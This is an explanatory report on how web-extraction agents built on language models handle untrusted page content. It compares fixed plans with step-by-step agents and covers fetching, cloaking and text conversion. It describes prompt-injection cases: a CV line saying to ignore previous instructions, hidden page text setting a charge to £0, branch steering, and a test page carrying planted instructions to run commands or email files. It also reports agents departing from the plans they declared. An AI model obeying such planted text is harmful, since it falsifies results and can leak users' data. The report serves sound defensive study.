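# Reliability of LLM web-extraction agents when page content shapes their outputs

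## What a fixed-plan web extraction agent does

Web extraction, also called web scraping or web information extraction, is the automatic collection of particular facts from web pages into a structured form, such as a table. Companies use it to track competitors' activities and prices, shopping sites use it to compare prices, and researchers use it to gather social media posts. *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques* (Ferrara, De Meo and colleagues, 2012) surveys more than a dozen such uses.

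In every use, a person lists the facts wanted, and the software opens a page and returns a value for each one. *AXE* (Mansour, Alshaer and El-Saban, 2026) gives the example of a shop page and a form with four blank entries: product title, price, manufacturer and colour. The system fills them in with "Apple iPhone 16 Pro Max", "$1,039.99", "Apple" and "Desert Titanium". The completed form for one page is a record, and each entry in it is a field.

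A web extraction agent is a program that uses a language model to do this work. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. It lets the agent handle pages that no programmer has looked at in advance, but it also makes the result depend more on a page's wording than it did with older methods.

### From hand-written rules to language models

Programmers began extracting data from the web in the early 1990s, at first with rules they wrote by hand. Many such rules rely on the structure of the page. A page arrives as HTML, which is text with tags that mark elements such as headings, tables and links. Because tags sit inside other tags, a browser can build a tree from them, called the Document Object Model (DOM). An extraction rule, also called a wrapper, can be a path through that tree. In XPath, the standard notation for such paths, `/html/body/table[1]/tbody/tr[3]/td[2]`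 selects the second cell in the third row of the first table.

If the price is in that cell, the rule returns it exactly, with almost no computation, on every page with the same layout. If the site adds a row above it, the rule returns something else or nothing. Websites change without notice, and even a minor change to a page's structure can break an XPath expression that worked on the previous version. Ferrara and colleagues call this lack of flexibility the major weakness of XPath, and therefore count maintenance as a stage in the life of every wrapper, after writing it and running it. The Python package *uk bin collection*, available on PyPI, covers household waste collection in the UK. It contains a separate script for each council it covers, and the user has to name the council's script as well as the address of the page.

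From the late 1990s, better tools reduced the labour. Some worked out a rule when a user clicked on an item in a page. Others learned a rule from a few pages on which people had marked the right values, a method called wrapper induction. These rules still depended on layout, and they could be fragile in other ways. For example, WIEN, one of the early learning systems, could not handle missing values.

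Language models removed the need for a rule. Given the text of an unfamiliar page and a list of fields, a model can write out the values. In practice, ordinary software runs before and after the model. Mansour and colleagues' system first deletes scripts and styling from the page. A small model then selects the parts of the page's tree relevant to the requested fields and uses them to fill in the values. Finally, a matching program searches the original page for the passage that best fits each answer.

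The drawback is cost, since every page needs at least one call to a model. In *SCRIBES*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reduce this cost by having a model write an extraction script from one page of a site. The script then runs on the site's other pages of similar layout without further calls. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEWEB-IE*, consider such hybrids a promising answer to both the fragility of hand-made rules and the expense of sending every page through a model. The saving depends on many pages sharing one layout, so a shop with a million product pages would benefit, but a survey of 2,000 towns, each with its own website and one relevant page, mostly would not.

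### An example with 2,000 towns

Suppose a consumer group wants to run such a survey to compare what towns charge for collecting garden waste. (The example and its figures are invented.) The group has the addresses of 2,000 town web pages and wants five fields from each: the annual charge, the charge for a second bin, the collection day, the service's start date and a contact number. That makes 2,000 records and 10,000 values. Nobody in the group is going to read 2,000 pages to check the values, which is why it wants an agent.

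Real pages of this kind can be ambiguous even when they are short. Braintree District Council's *Garden waste annual collection service* lists three amounts within a few lines: £55 for a year's subscription, £30 for each additional subscription and £37.25 for an additional or replacement bin. Either of the two smaller amounts could be "the charge for a second bin", and a household that wants one might have to pay both. Whoever requests the field has to define it before any agent can extract it correctly. The page also opens with a notice that sign-up for 2025/26 has closed, then gives a fee for the year from April 2026.

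### Step-by-step agents and fixed plans

A builder can organise an agent for this job in two ways. A step-by-step agent chooses each action after reading the latest page. The design comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, and the literature usually calls it by that name. Their agent produces thoughts (text that the model writes for its own later use) and actions, and each action brings back an observation. In one set-up the agent could search Wikipedia for an article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence that contained a given string, or finish with an answer. At step *t* the agent picks its action on the basis of a context

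*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an earlier action; thoughts join the context in the same way. The benefit is flexibility: an agent that finds no charge on a town's page can follow a link to the price list. The risk lies in the same formula. Every page the agent has opened is part of *c*ₜ, so text on any of them can affect what the agent does next.

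A fixed plan is a sequence of steps and branches that the agent settles from the user's request before it reads any page content. For one field on one town's page, the plan might be this program:

```
page = fetch(town.address)
text = convert_to_text(page)
charge = reading_model("Annual garden-waste charge in pounds?", text)
if not is_amount(charge): charge = "not found"
save(town.name, "annual charge", charge)
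```

The third line calls a reading model, which is a language model that turns page content into a value as one step of a fixed plan. It has no tools, so it cannot open another page or send a message. It can only return text, which ordinary software puts into the variable `charge`. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the idea, with a "quarantined" model for untrusted text and a "privileged" model with tools. Ordinary software passes values between the two under names such as `$VAR1`, so the privileged model receives only the name and not the text. Later papers use "quarantined model" or "LLM subroutine" for much the same thing.

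Control flow is which operations a program can run and in what order. In the program above, the operations are fetching, converting, reading, checking and saving, and no page can add a sixth. Data flow is how values from one place pass into later steps and the output. Here the page's text passes into the reading model, and the model's answer passes into the saved record. A page can also affect which branch runs, but only among branches already in the program. For example, if the page shows no charge and the model replies with something other than an amount, the fourth line stores "not found". Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), who call this design compile-and-execute in *Position*, note that the reading model may still return the wrong extraction but cannot add to the actions available to the agent.

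A plan is fixed only if software enforces it. Many agents write a plan at the start, then carry it out with a model that is free to depart from it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports tests of agents that declared a plan and then worked step by step. Only 22–45% of runs on three benchmarks kept to the structure of the declared plan. Software built to enforce each type of plan did preserve the structure. A plan that exists only in a model's prompt therefore does not reliably control what the agent does. The five lines above are a fixed plan because an interpreter runs them in order and no model decides which line comes next.

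### Prompt injection

Developers usually fix an agent's plan to defend against prompt injection, which is text placed in content so that a model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV in a single prompt and predicts what text should follow. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and the material they apply to.

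In a step-by-step agent, a line planted in a page might send the agent to another site or make it submit a form. A fixed plan prevents this, but the line can still change an extracted value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a three-line program that reads today's calendar, has a model format the entries and emails the result to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a fourth step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite all the text of the email.

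The equivalent for the garden-waste agent is a hidden line on a town's page that instructs the model to give the annual charge as £0. The program runs its five lines as planned and saves £0. Piet and colleagues call this outcome manipulation, in which page content changes the result of a task without changing the task or adding actions. They compare it to an attack that alters a variable in a running program rather than one that makes the program run new code. Their analysis excludes ordinary false statements, which would mislead a human reader too. That is reasonable for a security study, but a consumer group that publishes a table of charges also has to care about false statements.

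### Fidelity and truth

An extracted value can be wrong in two separate ways. A value fails on fidelity if it differs from what the page states. For example, a page might give the annual charge as £52 while the agent returns £40, perhaps because £40 is the price of a second bin. A value fails on truth if it is wrong about the world, whatever the page states. If a town has raised its charge to £58 but nobody has updated the page from £52, an agent that returns £52 has extracted the value faithfully, but the value is false.

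*Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 Google paper by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, uses this distinction to score websites by the accuracy of their facts. Its statistical model has one variable for whether a page provides a value and another for whether the value is correct. Without this separation, a mistake by the extraction software would count against a site that had the fact right.

Their small example uses eight pages, five extraction programs and one fact, Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give USA, two give Kenya and two give no nationality. In total, the programs extract USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times. This tie is misleading because the two least reliable programs produced six of the Kenya extractions but only two of the USA ones. The model can attribute many of the Kenya extractions to program errors once it estimates the reliability of the programs separately from that of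 the pages.

Their case contains all four combinations of fidelity and truth. For an annual charge, the combinations look like this:

| True charge | Charge on the page | Value returned | Fidelity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £52 | £52 | £52 | Yes | Yes |
| £52 | £52 | £40 | No | No |
| £58 | £52 | £52 | Yes | No |
| £58 | £52 | £58 | No | Yes |

The last row can occur when the page is out of date and the agent mistakenly takes the £58 listed for a replacement bin, which happens to match the true charge. The match is luck and probably won't hold next year. If a page gives no charge and the agent returns one anyway, fidelity fails whatever the true charge is.

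The two kinds of error need different remedies. Comparing each value with its page can expose the £40 but not the outdated £52, which matches the page. A model that reads pages better will only return the £52 more reliably. To catch that error, the group needs something beyond the page, such as a second source or a phone call to the town.

Page content can affect the 10,000 values at four points. The first is fetching, where the agent may receive a different version of the page from the one a resident sees, such as a cookie notice or an old stored copy. The second is conversion, where the software that turns HTML into text for the model may lose the table row that tied £52 to the words "annual charge". The third is reading, where the model has to pick one value from text that may also contain other amounts, last year's prices or a planted instruction. The fourth is the choice between pages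 that give different charges for the same town. A rule or a model makes this choice, and the content of the pages can influence it.

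## Writing the plan before any page is read

A person could write the five-line garden-waste program by hand, but an agent has to write such programs itself, for unforeseen requests and without looking at the pages. Piet and colleagues recommend a method called compile-and-execute for this. A developer prepares a set of functions for each website, a model writes a program that uses them, and an interpreter runs the program.

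### Compile-and-execute

The functions come first because a plan written before any page is read cannot rely on a browser's own operations. Piet and colleagues point out that what a click does depends on the page. The same spot on the screen may hold a product link on one page and a button that places an order on another. A typed function such as `get_reviews` has a stable meaning, with documentation that describes its inputs, the form of the data it returns and anything it changes on the site. Some websites offer such functions through an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other programs can call. Where a site has no API, a developer can write functions that operate a browser in the background.

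A model can help write these functions, but it may read live pages while doing so. Text planted in a comment could then lead it to put a hidden request inside `get_reviews`, and every later program that calls the function would send that request. Piet and colleagues therefore want people to write the functions by hand or validate them before use. They consider validation across many changing sites an open problem.

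Next, a code-writing model, the compiler, receives the user's request and the documentation. It can search the documentation, check its code for type errors, test the code on invented responses and revise it as often as needed, because none of this involves content from the live site. Once the compiler finishes, the program is final.

An interpreter then runs the program. It allows only approved library operations, the website functions and reading models, and it does not run code produced during the run. When a step requires interpretation, a reading model receives the text and must return a value that fits a schema, which is the form declared in the program, such as a number or one of three labels. The interpreter rejects any answer that does not fit the schema and assigns any other answer to a variable. The interpreter is deterministic, so the same returned values always lead to the same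 instructions, but a reading model can still give different answers about the same page on two runs.

The schema check covers only the form of an answer. If the schema asks for an amount in pounds, both £40 and £52 pass.

### How many web tasks fit a fixed plan

Piet and colleagues estimated how widely the method applies using 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that tests web agents on simulated websites. They sorted the tasks by whether someone could write a complete program for each from the request and the interface documentation alone.

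| Website | Tasks | No model needed at run time | Reading model needed | Replanning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 192 | 154 | 38 | 0 |
| Shop administration | 184 | 151 | 33 | 0 |
| Code hosting (GitLab) | 204 | 185 | 19 | 0 |
| Forum | 129 | 106 | 23 | 0 |
| Map | 128 | 101 | 27 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| All | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) | 0 |

Annotators assigned these labels by hand, and no agent ran the tasks. One of six annotators labelled each site's tasks, and all six then settled disagreements together, so there is no measure of how often two annotators would have differed. The labels also assume that every site has a complete and trustworthy interface, but the forum's real API has 16 operations and supports only 33% of the forum tasks.

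The 81% is a poor guide to extraction. A shop's database already holds each price in its own field, so a program can compare prices without a model. Wikipedia's facts are mostly in prose, and 21 of its 23 tasks need a model to read the text. One example, "Find birthplace of X", has a fixed program whose output depends on the page's content. Most of the garden-waste fields are like this too.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

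Let *q* be the request, *x* the content of the page, *g* the reading model and *P* the plan. The output is then

*y* = *P*(*q*, *g*(*q*, *x*)).

The compiler wrote the program *P* from *q* and the interface documentation, before *x* was available. Replacing the page *x* with a different page *x′* therefore leaves *P* unchanged, and *P* can perform only the operations the compiler wrote. In a step-by-step agent, the same replacement could also change the operations.

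The output has no such protection, because *x* still enters through *g*. If *g*(*q*, *x*) is £52 and *g*(*q*, *x′*) is £0, the same program stores £52 for *x* and £0 for *x′*. Extraction is an extreme case because *P* does little more than check the answer and store it. Apart from that check, *y* is *g*(*q*, *x*), so anyone who can control the reading model's answer controls the field.

A strict schema narrows the range of possible errors. A yes-or-no field has only one wrong answer, while a charge in whole pence from £0 to £200 has 20,000. A free-text field can hold almost anything.

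An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. A fake button or hidden element misleads the model that looks at the page, and the program takes a valid path that the attacker prefers. The garden-waste program, for example, might have a branch that opens a town's price list when the main page doesn't list a charge. Planted text could make the reading model report that the charge is missing, and the program would read the price list instead.

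Piet and colleagues distinguish control-flow hijacking from outcome manipulation and plain misinformation. In control-flow hijacking, planted text makes the agent perform operations outside the user's task, such as sending private data to a stranger. A fixed plan rules out hijacking if the interpreter and the website functions are sound, but it does not rule out outcome manipulation or misinformation.

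Outcome manipulation can be hard to distinguish from misinformation. One example of outcome manipulation is a forum post that mentions many books but is worded so that one looks like the only recommendation. This wording might also mislead a hurried human reader.

Their analysis also treats website owners as trusted because owners have little reason to attack their own users. This is reasonable for an agent that shops on a customer's behalf, but weaker for a price survey, where a page's owner may gain from a wrong entry in the results.

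### Baya, a working version

Chow, Zhu and colleagues built an agent of this kind, called Baya (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, 2026). They prepared the website functions by hand for four WebArena sites: the shop, its administration pages, GitLab and the forum. A coding agent with no network access writes a Python program and tests it on invented responses. A separate process then runs the program on the live site.

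Real sites have undocumented rules, so programs often fail at first. Baya may rewrite a failed program up to three times, and the compiler receives only restricted error messages, such as a notice that a filter name is invalid. The messages must not repeat anything from a page, because page text could then influence the plan. An extraction agent needs the same rule. An error such as "could not read an amount in", followed by the sentence it could not read, would pass the town's text straight to the compiler.

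The main test used 581 tasks and three models. Chow and colleagues excluded tasks that span several sites and 42 others that were ambiguous or impossible. They compared Baya with two step-by-step agents, one of which had a browser plus the same website functions and guidance as Baya. They tested security with WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in web content, using 84 attack cases on GitLab and the forum.

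| | Baya | Step-by-step, browser and API | Step-by-step, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (utility) | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Average time per task | 327 s | 87 s | 60 s |
| Average model cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

The attack figures count cases in which planted text influenced the agent's intermediate actions. Attackers seldom reached their final goal, even against the step-by-step agents. Their success rate was zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of agent, model and site, and 5.6% in the other. A content-masking agent, which hides untrusted parts of a page from its main model, also held attacks to 0% on GitLab but completed fewer tasks there.

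Baya's lead in completed tasks depends heavily on the model. It was 22.9 percentage points over the better of the two step-by-step agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the shop's administration pages, the step-by-step agent with API access beat Baya with two of the three models. Some of Baya's lead may also come from better tools rather than from using a fixed plan instead of an adaptive one. Its compiler ran inside commercial coding tools such as Claude Code, while the step-by-step agents called the models directly and had at most 30 steps.

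Chow and colleagues describe one failure that matters for extraction. The task was to report how many orders a customer had completed in four months and what they had cost. The step-by-step agent filtered the orders by status and date but not by customer, and it reported another customer's figures without detecting the error. Baya's program filtered by all three, and its tests had checked the query before the run.

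The results are of little use, though, to somebody who needs correct values from prose. Only 11 of the 627 programs analysed called a model at run time, so the experiment barely tested *g*. Chow and colleagues also explicitly exclude outcome manipulation and misinformation from their security goals. The 0% means that none of the attacks got Baya to act for the attacker, but it doesn't estimate how often planted text would change an extracted charge.

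### Choosing between a fixed and an adaptive plan

Few studies compare the two approaches on extraction itself. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, had three systems list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 machine-learning papers. A fixed workflow processed each paper by prompting a model for dataset names and then for the details of each dataset. Two "reflective" agents did the same but scored their intermediate results and could retry poor ones. One used rules to evaluate its results, and the other also used a model to criticise them.

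The workflow produced 158 records, the rule-based agent 165 and the other agent 168. The workflow included a link to the dataset in about 30 records (19.0%), the rule-based agent in about 27 (16.4%) and the other agent in about 31 (18.5%). The lists differed more in content than in these totals. The workflow and the second agent shared 138 records, while 20 appeared only in the workflow's list and 30 only in the agent's. Without a complete list of correct answers, it is impossible to say which list was better. The two agents together wrote a log about seven times as long as the workflow's.

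Each system ran only once, so a gap of ten records could be chance. All three used the same small model, and the documents were PDFs rather than web pages. The two agents also followed a fixed outline, so the study mainly tests retries. Zhang and colleagues designed a fourth system that would choose its next tool freely, but they had not run it. The study gives no strong reason to prefer either approach. One case does show how retries might help. The model's critique included the points that the extraction relied on a shortened text and that the experiments section might name more datasets.

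The case for a program is stronger when the facts form a long list. In *WebLists*, Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 200 tasks, such as collecting every job advert on a company's site. Their own agent works through the first item step by step, turns its actions into a program and runs that program on the remaining items. It found 66% of the correct rows, compared with 31% for the best ordinary step-by-step agent, which tended to stop too early. But only 72.5% of the rows it returned were correct, compared with 82.0% for the step-by-step agent, partly because some of its extraction rules matched too much. The models are old by now, but there is still no reason for a loop in a program to stop early. Because the agent reads the site before it writes the program, this is not strictly a fixed plan, and text on the first page could shape what the program does.

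A similar compromise can remove the time penalty seen with Baya. In *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), one agent explores a website in advance and stores a map of its pages and operations. A second agent uses the map to write a whole program in one step, and a step-by-step agent takes over if the program fails. The system completed 91.2% of 655 WebArena tasks, 8.5 percentage points more than Claude Code working step by step, in about a third of the time and at about an eighth of the running cost. The savings covered the cost of exploration after 39 to 101 tasks. However, exploration and the step-by-step fallback both expose a model to live pages, so the system gives up some of the protection that Baya was built to provide.

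Speed matters even less for the garden-waste survey, because five minutes spent writing one program can cover all 2,000 towns. A mistake in the plan matters more, because the program will repeat it in every record. If the compiler takes "second bin" to mean a replacement bin, the program will look for the wrong information for every town. Before the full run, a builder should settle such points with the user and test the program on a few dozen towns.

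Step-by-step agents do better when the plan's author could not have predicted what the pages would require. Piet and colleagues give the example of a search for a project called "COVID location tracker" that finds nothing because the project's description lacks the word "tracker". A step-by-step agent can then try "COVID location", but a fixed program can do so only if its author thought of it in advance. Piet and colleagues prefer step-by-step agents for sites whose structure changes often, for open-ended exploration and for work across many sites that nobody has prepared. Zhong and colleagues also found that adapting along the way often helps with tasks that have noisy search results.

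Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that older security tests make fixed plans look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. With no attack, an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of them. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, an earlier design that fixes the program in advance, but it was of little use because it completed none of the tasks with any of four models.

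*Trident* (2026) reports a similar result on 45 tasks, such as doing whatever a caterer's email asks. With no attack present, CaMeL completed 7.4% to 8.9% of runs. The fixed program caused only some of the failures. In 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, a separate rule against using untrusted data in certain operations stopped 574, and the reading model's extraction failed in 377.

*Trident* proposes a system that lets the plan change but limits what the planner can learn from a page. The planner never sees untrusted text. It can ask a reading model questions that have a fixed list of possible answers, and a monitor counts the answers in bits. If the planner has received *β* bits of answers and *σ* bits of error feedback, planted text can steer it to one of at most 2^(*β*+*σ*) courses of action. The system completed 54% to 74% of runs under attack, and no attack succeeded when a careful user reviewed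 its requests for approval. The bound is loose, since the median run used 19 to 26 bits of answers, and 19 bits allow more than 500,000 courses of action. *Trident* credits the results mainly to the rules on operations, the user's review and hiding the text from the planner. Other extracted values are passed on in sealed form and do not count towards the limit, so even this guarantee does not ensure that a charge is correct.

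None of these adaptive tasks is an extraction task. The garden-waste request specifies every operation in advance and needs only values from the pages, so a fixed plan suits it. If the group already has each page's address, it needs only to fetch and convert the pages, not a full set of website functions. Fields are difficult when they appear only after some interaction, such as a collection day shown once a resident enters a postcode. A plan can include the form for one known site but could hardly include the forms for 2,000 different sites.

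It therefore makes sense to run the fixed plan for every town before dealing with those marked "not found". Piet and colleagues warn against silently handing failures to an ordinary step-by-step agent, because a page could then gain influence over the agent's actions by making the program fail. They suggest stopping with an error, rewriting the program from error codes alone, or, with the user's agreement, switching to a step-by-step agent with reduced powers. For the survey, the last option could mean an agent that can only open pages on the town's own site. It could still return a wrong charge, so the group should mark which records came from it and check a larger share of them by hand.

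## Fetching a page and converting it to text

The reading model receives only the text that the program has fetched and converted. If the charge is lost at either step, no model can read it, and if extra text gets through, the model has to process that too.

### What the server sends back

A fetch starts with a request to the site's server. The visiting software identifies itself in the request's User-Agent string (as Chrome, for example, or as ChatGPT-User), and the network address indicates the visitor's rough location. Depending on these, the site may send a page in another language or currency, show a cookie notice or refuse the request.

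Many pages also arrive almost empty, with a script that fills in the content once a browser runs it. A program that only downloads the HTML misses that content, but an agent that controls a real browser can get it if the agent waits for the script to finish.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how much a visitor's name affects what websites return. They fetched pages from 4,705 popular websites in October 2026, as Chrome and as 15 other kinds of visitor, keeping the software and network address the same. A visitor named ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Only 0.5% of sites refused a visitor named Firefox, and 5.7% refused an unknown research bot. Of the refusals aimed at AI fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt, the file that lists which bots may visit, did not exclude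 them.

Many sites reject requests that use an AI company's name but come from an address that doesn't belong to the company. Anthropic's own fetcher, using Anthropic's published addresses, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. The software also matters, as about a tenth of sites refused a program that called itself Chrome but was not a full browser. Location had some effect. In a smaller test on homepages, sites refused ChatGPT-User 16.0% of the time from a home connection and 11.9% from an Australian data centre.

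A refusal can corrupt the data because it usually comes with its own page. If the garden-waste program ignores the error code, it converts the refusal notice to text and asks the reading model for the annual charge. The model finds none, so the program stores "not found", as if the town published no charge. Among 78 less popular government sites, 12.8% refused AI fetchers. At that rate, about 250 of the 2,000 towns would get a false "not found", although 78 sites from around the world are weak evidence about towns.

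The program therefore needs a separate result, "refused", for error codes and block pages. An agent could avoid many refusals by identifying itself as Chrome, which removed 61% of them in one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. But that would disguise the agent from sites whose operators may have chosen to exclude it, and the consumer group can look up the refused towns by hand.

### Different content for AI visitors

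Sites refuse bots more often than they send them altered pages. Most altered pages have little to do with AI, since the unknown research bot also received one on 2.9% of sites. Some sites send any bot a shorter page. Others send a version with the scripts already run, which may suit an extraction agent better than the normal page.

Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive, three of them in software documentation. The fourth was a news publisher whose AI version carried a bank's sponsored copy, which matches Time's practice. In Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, discusses the practice openly, and the ads are labelled "sponsored content".

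Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested the same Time articles under the names of different browsers and AI agents. Requests under Chrome's name received ordinary HTML, while those under the names of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity received a text-only version. About a quarter of the text-only versions had an advertisement between the headline and the article, and it took up 41% to 70% of the file. One bank's advertisement consists partly of questions and answers, including one about which online banks have no cash-machine fees. A model reading such a page to find a bank's fees could easily take them from the advertisement.

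Lane's first test, which used the command-line tool curl, wrongly suggested that Time blocked several of these agents. Requests sent from Python under the same names succeeded. Time's bot filter probably treated the way curl sets up an encrypted connection as suspicious. Anyone who tests a site for special treatment should therefore repeat the test with a second program. They should also fetch the page twice as an ordinary browser, because Chen and colleagues found that the text differed between two Chrome fetches on 7.2% of sites.

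The 5% figure for altered pages also leaves out the kind of change that would matter most to a price survey. Chen and colleagues broke each page into every run of five consecutive words and flagged a page when the two sets of runs were more than 5% dissimilar. Changing one price affects five runs in each version. For two pages of *n* runs each, the dissimilarity is then

1 − (*n* − 5)/(*n* + 5) = 10/(*n* + 5),

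which drops below 5% once *n* passes 195. Their second test looks for added sentences and would usually miss a changed price too. A site could therefore quote AI visitors a different price, on any page longer than about 200 words, without appearing in these figures. There is no evidence that sites do this often, but the study could not have found it.

### What each format keeps

Most of a page's HTML is irrelevant to the facts on it. In a benchmark from *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), pages averaged 44,706 tokens of raw HTML but only 2,304 tokens of main content. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Builders therefore convert the page before a model reads it, and each format loses different information.

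Plain text keeps only the words. Markdown adds simple marks for headings, links and tables. An accessibility tree, which the browser prepares for screen readers, gives the role and name of each element on the page. Screenshots work only with models that accept images.

| Format | What it loses | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | Content that scripts add later, unless a browser has run them | Comments, code, menus and hidden text |
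| Plain text | Table structure, links, colour, crossings-out, images | Hidden text, unless the converter checks the page's styling |
| Markdown | Colour, position, merged table cells | Hidden text, and often the written descriptions of images |
| Accessibility tree | Colour and most of the layout | Image descriptions, labels for screen readers, white text on white |
| Screenshot | Link addresses, closed panels, anything outside the frame | Banners and advertisements, including words inside pictures |

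Tables cause particular trouble for price surveys. Suppose a town publishes this one (invented) and did not offer second bins in the first year:

| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| First bin | £49 | £52 |
| Second bin | | £40 |

A converter that separates cells only with spaces turns the last row into "Second bin £40". The text no longer shows which year the £40 belongs to, so no later step can recover it.

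Common converters differ a good deal in how they handle tables. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-source converters. jusText generally removed tables. Resiliparse separated cells with spaces and sometimes ran columns together, and Trafilatura wrote Markdown tables but could lose the contents of cells. Ma and colleagues scored how much of a table's structure survived, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave Trafilatura 0.34 and Resiliparse 0.02. Resiliparse's score probably makes it look worse than it is, since its output has no table markup to compare. Li and colleagues also trained models on each converter's output, and those trained on Resiliparse's output scored best on questions about tables.

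Ma and colleagues' converter, which scored 0.74, uses a small language model to label each block of the page as main content or not. Ordinary code then converts the blocks labeled as main content. Because the model outputs only labels, it cannot alter a price, but it can discard the block that contains one. The software also removes side panels from the model's input, so a charge listed there would probably be missing from the converted text.

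### One page, two texts

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) shows how a person and a model can get different text from the same page. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections. It listed an annual subscription of £52, a £40 charge for a second bin, and collections on Tuesdays or Thursdays depending on the district. It also contained six instructions for AI readers. One was to say that the subscription was free, and the others were to do things such as run a command or email private files.

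Saxton used a text extractor that keeps text in the HTML even when styling hides it. Two of the instructions never reached a model, and four arrived looking just like the collection days. The first results column below gives Saxton's findings, and the other two columns follow from how browsers build those formats.

| Where Saxton put the instruction | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
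|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No | No |
| Block that the styling hides | Yes | No | No |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description of an image (alt text) | No | Yes | No |
| One-pixel element, hidden from screen readers | Yes | No | No |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Raw HTML would have passed on all six.

Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the model answered £52 and £40 with the right collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. The result is good, but it comes from one page with one set of wordings, on one person's system. Saxton doesn't rely on the model to refuse. Separate software blocks any write, send or run operation once an agent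 has read a page, though it would not have stopped a model from answering "free" instead of giving the prices.

### How much the format affects accuracy

*Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could list every fact on a page, such as each value in a table with its row and column labels. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of listed facts that are right with the share of the page's facts that the model found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both reached 77% on pages that people had cleaned of menus and advertisements. On whole pages, GPT-4o scored highest with only 28%, even though Trafilatura had already processed the pages.

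Cleaning explains only part of that drop. The models had three worked examples for the cleaned pages and none for the whole ones. The whole pages also came from different websites and averaged 121 facts each, compared with 26 for the cleaned pages. Llama 3.1 70B offers a fairer comparison because it had no examples in either case, and its score fell from 67% to 19%. The clearest evidence about conversion comes from the same model, which scored 19% on whole pages converted with Trafilatura and 13% on the original HTML of those pages.

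Answering one question about a page is much easier than listing everything on it. Accuracy on questions fell only from 95% on cleaned pages to 76% on whole ones. The garden-waste survey asks for five particular facts, so the question-answering figures are a better guide to it than the listing figures. Even so, these older models got about one answer in four wrong on whole pages.

Kim, Kim and Jeong (2025) found an even larger effect of format in *NEXT-EVAL*. They gave 164 saved pages, each in three forms, to a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to find the repeated records on each page, such as the products in a list. "Flat JSON" lists each piece of text with its DOM path, for example "£52" with `/html/body/table[1]/tbody/tr[3]/td[2]`. "Hierarchical JSON" nests the text to match the page's DOM tree, and "slimmed HTML" is the original HTML without most of its attributes.

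| Input | F1 | Pages with at least one empty record | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat JSON | 0.957 | 3% | 116,698 |
| Hierarchical JSON | 0.405 | 60% | 34,107 |
| Slimmed HTML | 0.101 | 91% | 86,084 |

The study scored only the paths that the model gave as answers. With flat JSON, the model could copy each path from its input, but with HTML it had to work the path out by counting elements. A model could read £52 correctly from the HTML and still score nothing, so these scores do not show that models can barely read HTML. The result does support giving the model a label for each piece of text if the agent needs to track where a value came from.

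The models in both studies date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones very likely do better. Newer comparisons of formats are scarce, and the closest concerns PDFs. *CLEAR* (2026) tested models on 19 questions about figures in papers, using either the original PDF or a Markdown version. The models did better with Markdown in four of six matched pairs. Three of them could open the original image when the text was not enough, and they answered correctly from the text alone in 258 of 342 cases.

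### Losses that raise no alarm

A converter can drop information without any sign of failure. Two studies from 2026 show this for documents, but neither tested web pages.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, collected policy documents whose authors had marked some requirements in red or with a highlighter, and asked a model to list the requirements singled out this way. F1 was 0.690 when the converted text kept the marks, 0.150 with the popular converter Docling and 0.075 with plain text. Every version was well formed and contained the words, so the software reported success and monitoring detected no problem. With Docling the model often guessed, and it wrongly listed unmarked requirements about four times as often.

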